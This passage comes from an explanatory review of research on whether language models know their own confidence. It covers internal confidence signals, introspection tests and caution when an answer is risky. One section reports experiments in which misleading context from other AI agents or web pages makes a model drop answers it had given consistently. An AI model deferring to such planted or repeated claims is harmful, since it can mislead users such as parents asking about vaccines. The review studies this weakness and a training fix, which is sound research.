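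To test whether the model was simply reading off its finished answer, the researchers took the prediction from the middle of the network, before the model computes its output probabilities. These predictions still followed consistency but largely stopped following accuracy. The middle of the network therefore already contained information about how settled the answer was.

This challenges an argument by Cash and colleagues, who distinguish clues about a task, such as its difficulty, from clues in a person's experience of doing it, such as how easily an answer came to mind. They think models almost certainly have only the first kind. Models may not feel anything when an answer comes easily, but how concentrated their answers are seems to provide a similar clue. Yax and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's confidence in what they perceive also follows their consistency more closely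 than their accuracy.

Checking its own internal state doesn't protect a model from a falsehood it has learned thoroughly, such as a widely copied rumour about a vaccine. Yax and colleagues suspect that such errors can't be detected from the model's internal state. To catch them, a model would need outside evidence, such as a source it has reason to trust.

The study provides only limited evidence about ordinary chatbots. Its models were small and answered without reasoning, and the training left each one able to predict its accuracy but unable to answer the questions. The study shows what information training can extract from a model, which may be more than the model uses in a conversation.

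Other experiments rule out the teacher's method more directly. Liu and colleagues describe studies in which researchers add the pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity, then ask whether the model detects it. The conversation doesn't reveal the concept, so someone reading the text couldn't identify it. Models sometimes identify it correctly, but not reliably. In other studies, models given examples could report some features of their internal activity, but only a small part of it. Both results are evidence that models have some access to their internal states, although detecting an added concept is very different from detecting a mistake about measles.

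### Acting on uncertainty

Servajean and Servajean also tested control, by changing the stakes. Their prompts sometimes specified that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. They then measured how far the model avoided that answer, using the decision criterion from signal detection theory:

*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate))

As in the formula for d′, *z* converts proportions into standard deviations. Suppose a model classifies "the" as missing from 84% of the sentences where it is missing and from 16% of those where it isn't. Its *c* is 0, so it favours neither answer. With a warning in the prompt that "missing" is the risky answer, the model gives that answer for only 66% and 5% of these sentences, respectively. Its *c* is now about 0.6 but its d′ is still about 2, so it has become more cautious without becoming worse at the task.

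GPT-5 became more cautious about the risky answer in all three tasks, with *c* always beyond 0.6 in the appropriate direction. DeepSeek and Mistral usually did too, though some of their shifts were too small to count. The models were told only which answer was risky, not how to adjust.

In most comparisons, d′ didn't clearly change, which suggests that the models switched answers mainly in close cases. If they had avoided the risky answer by switching at random, including answers they had good reason to be sure of, d′ would have fallen. In the example, switching enough "missing" answers at random to reach 66% would reduce d′ from 2 to about 1.6. The evidence from GPT-5 is less clear, because its d′ changed by as much as 41% between conditions. Even switching in close cases may not mean that the models were acting on their own uncertainty, because those cases might simply be sentences that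 anyone would find hard.

The Google DeepMind and Princeton team changed the confidence signals directly, so their result, described earlier, is stronger evidence that internal confidence affects behaviour. Servajean and Servajean add that models can take the stakes into account. A chatbot that could do this reliably would give a vaccine's release date without checking, but would check before telling a parent that the vaccine is safe for her child.

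Besides choosing the safer of two answers, real tasks often require deciding how to divide limited effort between problems and when to give up on one and move on. Liu and colleagues report that models are poor at both. In one study, researchers trained a separate detector on a model's internal activity and used it to improve decisions about when to use tools, which suggests that the model held useful information it did not act on by itself.

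### Confident answers that give way

If a model gives the same correct answer 30 times out of 30, its implicit confidence is about as high as it can be. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that the model Qwen3-30B answered correctly all 30 times. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer after seeing several other AI agents agree on Jacob Palis.

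A model can have good reason to change its answer, such as an updated vaccine schedule or several independent witnesses who contradict it. But some of Xu and colleagues' tests gave no such reason. The other agents or documents never proposed a wrong answer and only stated true facts about a different person or thing. These tests checked whether the mention alone would shift the model's answer towards that person or thing.

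Xu and colleagues suggest that an answer is sturdier when the model also knows the facts around it. They measured this by asking related questions and combining the results:

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is how often the model gets the original question right, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same rates for the *m* related questions. Suppose a model always answers correctly that children need two doses of the MMR vaccine. It is right 90% of the time on each of two related questions, which diseases the vaccine covers and when the first dose is due, but only 40% of the time on each of two others, when the second dose is due and who shouldn't have the vaccine. Its score is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4)^(1/4), or 0.6. Another model that also always gets the number of doses right could score 0.95 if it did better on the related questions.

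All the answers in the main experiments were perfectly consistent before any interference, so ordinary consistency couldn't have predicted which would withstand it. The new score partly predicted this. When the researchers added one piece of interference from other agents, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest. For the version that reasons before answering, accuracy fell by 11.3 and 22.6 points. The pattern was similar in two other models.

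The models often abandoned even high-scoring answers, so knowing the surrounding facts helps but isn't enough. On low-scoring questions, only the reasoning version sometimes declined to answer instead of adopting the wrong answer. Declining is a better response to conflicting information than a confident guess. Xu and colleagues also developed a training method that rewards a model for giving the same answer in different contexts. The method made newly learned facts about 30% less fragile.

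Even if a chatbot honestly reports high confidence, the parent may learn little about how it will answer after searching the web. If the search returns several pages repeating a vaccine myth, the model may abandon an answer it would otherwise have given every time. A useful test would therefore compare the model's answer and confidence before and after it reads the pages, and check whether the pages gave it a good reason to change either one.
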